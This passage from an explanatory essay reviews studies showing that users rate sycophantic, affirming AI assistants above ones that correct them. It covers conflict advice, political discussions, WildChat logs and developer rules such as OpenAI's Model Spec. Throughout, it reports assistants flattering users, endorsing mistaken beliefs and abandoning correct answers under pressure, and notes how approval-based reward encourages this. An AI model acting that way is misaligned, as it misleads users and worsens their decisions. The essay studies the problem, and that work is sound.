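| Effect of affirming replies | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
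| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The participants who imagined being in a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

This is a direct case of people giving better ratings to the answer that left them with a worse judgement, if the Reddit verdicts were right. Those verdicts reflect one community's norms, so they are a weaker standard than a gold label. The real conflicts had no outside verdict, and some of the people who felt they were in the right may have been. The experiments also had no neutral assistant, because people often read neutral replies as approval.

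One of the experiments varied tone separately from affirmation, giving some people a warm, human-like reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how much affirmation changed people's judgement. It affected one kind of trust but not the ratings of quality, so developers may not be able to improve the ratings of corrections by making them friendlier.

### Choosing an assistant that disagrees

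*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* comes closer than ratings on a scale to showing how many people would vote for each answer. In one of its five studies, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about personal matters with three assistants. One assistant agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, but all three had the same instructions about tone. Each person then chose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the assistant that agreed.

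We can work out from the paper's test statistic that the other two assistants got 25.0% and 20.4%, but not which got which. If we extend the earlier choice rule to three options, the reward for the assistant that challenged people was 0.78 to 0.98 lower than the reward for the one that agreed. In the medical example, where 80% of raters preferred the false answer, the gap was 1.39 in favor of the false answer.

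However, the challenging assistant questioned people's views whether or not they were mistaken, while honest correction would address only mistakes. People's reasons for their choices are more encouraging. Those who chose the agreeable assistant more often said that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. In another study with 391 people, an agreeable assistant got higher ratings than a neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but not for information. A developer who asked users to rate separately how informative and how pleasant an answer was might therefore get a less biased signal than from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

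*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini in political discussions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful. Two others were told to flatter the user, one mildly and one strongly, and the fourth had no special instructions. Each of 200 people discussed three proposals, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version well below the one without special instructions, even though it had been told to be respectful: 0.78 points lower for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

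Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with users often. People became less sure of themselves in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary model, though this result became uncertain after Naveed and Fain allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. The proposals had no right answer, so lower confidence wasn't necessarily an improvement. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate people's dislike of disagreement from their dislike of the way the model expressed it.

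In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that validation made people enjoy chatbots that flattered them, while one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme. If the two can be separated, a model could give people some of the validation without the slanted facts. The bias explanation in the medical example does a little of this by saying that many people expect 90% and why. It treats the mistake as natural, which may make it easier to accept.

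Users can notice that an assistant is flattering them and still consider it unbiased. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), users rated highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than others, with averages more than two standard deviations apart. But Rathje and colleagues found that people viewed flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, and Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called the affirming assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest". These findings are compatible because someone can see that an assistant agrees with them about everything and conclude that it has good judgement. This is a particular problem for a model that names the user's bias, because the user may decide that the model is biased instead.

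### Corrections in ordinary conversations

Most of these studies concern conflicts, politics and personal decisions. For factual mistakes, the best evidence from ordinary use comes from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, selected 1,777 conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's and the user replied. Users disputed or rejected the assistant's response after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements.

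About four in five users who replied to a clear challenge didn't push back. Among 50 challenges that Huang picked at random, which would include milder ones, the figure was closer to nine in ten. Users who didn't push back may not have agreed, and users were slightly more likely to leave after a challenge. Still, open resistance to correction is much less common than the studies of personal advice might suggest.

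The more important comparison is between an honest correction and agreement with a mistake. Nobody had recorded the right answers in these conversations, so Huang used a language model to judge whether the assistant's position was correct. The study also looked at simulated users, which developers often use in place of people to test assistants. A GPT model read each conversation and wrote the user's next message.

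| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly challenged the user | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Endorsed a mistaken belief | 12.2% | 58.1% |

If a developer counted pushback as a bad rating, real users would rate honest correction lower than false agreement. The simulated users would do the reverse, by a wide margin. They tended to check the facts, and sometimes argued against the belief they were supposed to hold. A developer who tested bias explanations on this simulator would conclude that honesty wins approval, when it might not with real users. Other simulators responded to disagreement more like real users, but several pushed back far too often.

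The difference among real users is small and may not be reliable. When a second model judged a smaller set of challenges, users had pushed back on only 13.8% of the correct ones, hardly more often than when the assistant endorsed a mistake. The assistant's replies weren't assigned at random, so the topics could explain part of the difference. A model that makes the same error as the user would also record a correct challenge as a mistaken one. This seriously limits what conversation logs can show about the proposal, because the errors that matter most are hard to recognise.

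### When people see who was right

People reward accuracy when they can observe it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had seen an assistant's track record rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 if it was usually unhelpful and 4.1 if it was helpful. They also liked the unhelpful one less. But an assistant with a mixed record scored 3.9, almost as high as the helpful one, even though participants recognised that it was wrong more often. This is discouraging because users of a model that is honest on most questions and deceptive on a few might notice some of the errors and hardly lower their opinion of it.

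How people receive a correction may also depend on its subject. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people agreed with an AI more often when checking facts than when evaluating opinions. A correction about false alarms in medical tests may therefore meet less resistance than one about a quarrel with a friend. But these people were reporting their beliefs, and people may accept a correction without enjoying it or giving it a thumbs up.

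### Correction by rule

Developers can write rules for how a model should behave when a user is wrong, and reward it for following them, rather than leave the decision to users. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. A version from early 2025 tells the assistant not to be sycophantic and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*, to act as a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". Techyes, a news site, reports that the assistant should politely correct false statements in users' questions.

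Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's constitution*, the equivalent document for Anthropic's models, that the model should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". They count giving a vague answer to placate someone as a failure of honesty, and they rule out even white lies. Both companies therefore want roughly what the original proposal describes, a model that corrects people kindly, but neither makes this depend on whether people like being corrected.

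OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. It lists agreement with the Model Spec among the things it considers when choosing reward signals, but if a rule determines only part of the reward, approval can outweigh it. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials looked good. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests it published in March 2026 to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec.

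The written rules had not eliminated the behaviour by the time of Naveed and Fain's study. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini gave the answer that matched the user's stated view between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time on three sets of questions, where a model that ignored the user's view would do so about 50% of the time. The researchers also asked it questions that invite common misconceptions, then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. The model ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the version instructed to be objective, although the two were about equally accurate on general knowledge questions with no pressure. The written instruction therefore made the model much better at keeping to a correct answer, but users rated that version lower. A developer who wants the improvement has to value it more than the higher ratings.

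Explanations could still help under such a rule, but they would have to persuade the developer's graders instead of the user. Graders have more time, have no personal stake in the user's belief and can look things up. But when they judge whether an answer followed the rule, graders who believe the 90% figure will mark the 9% answer as a mistake. They may even reward the model for telling a user who had correctly worked out 9% that she was wrong, whereas a flattering model would have agreed with her.
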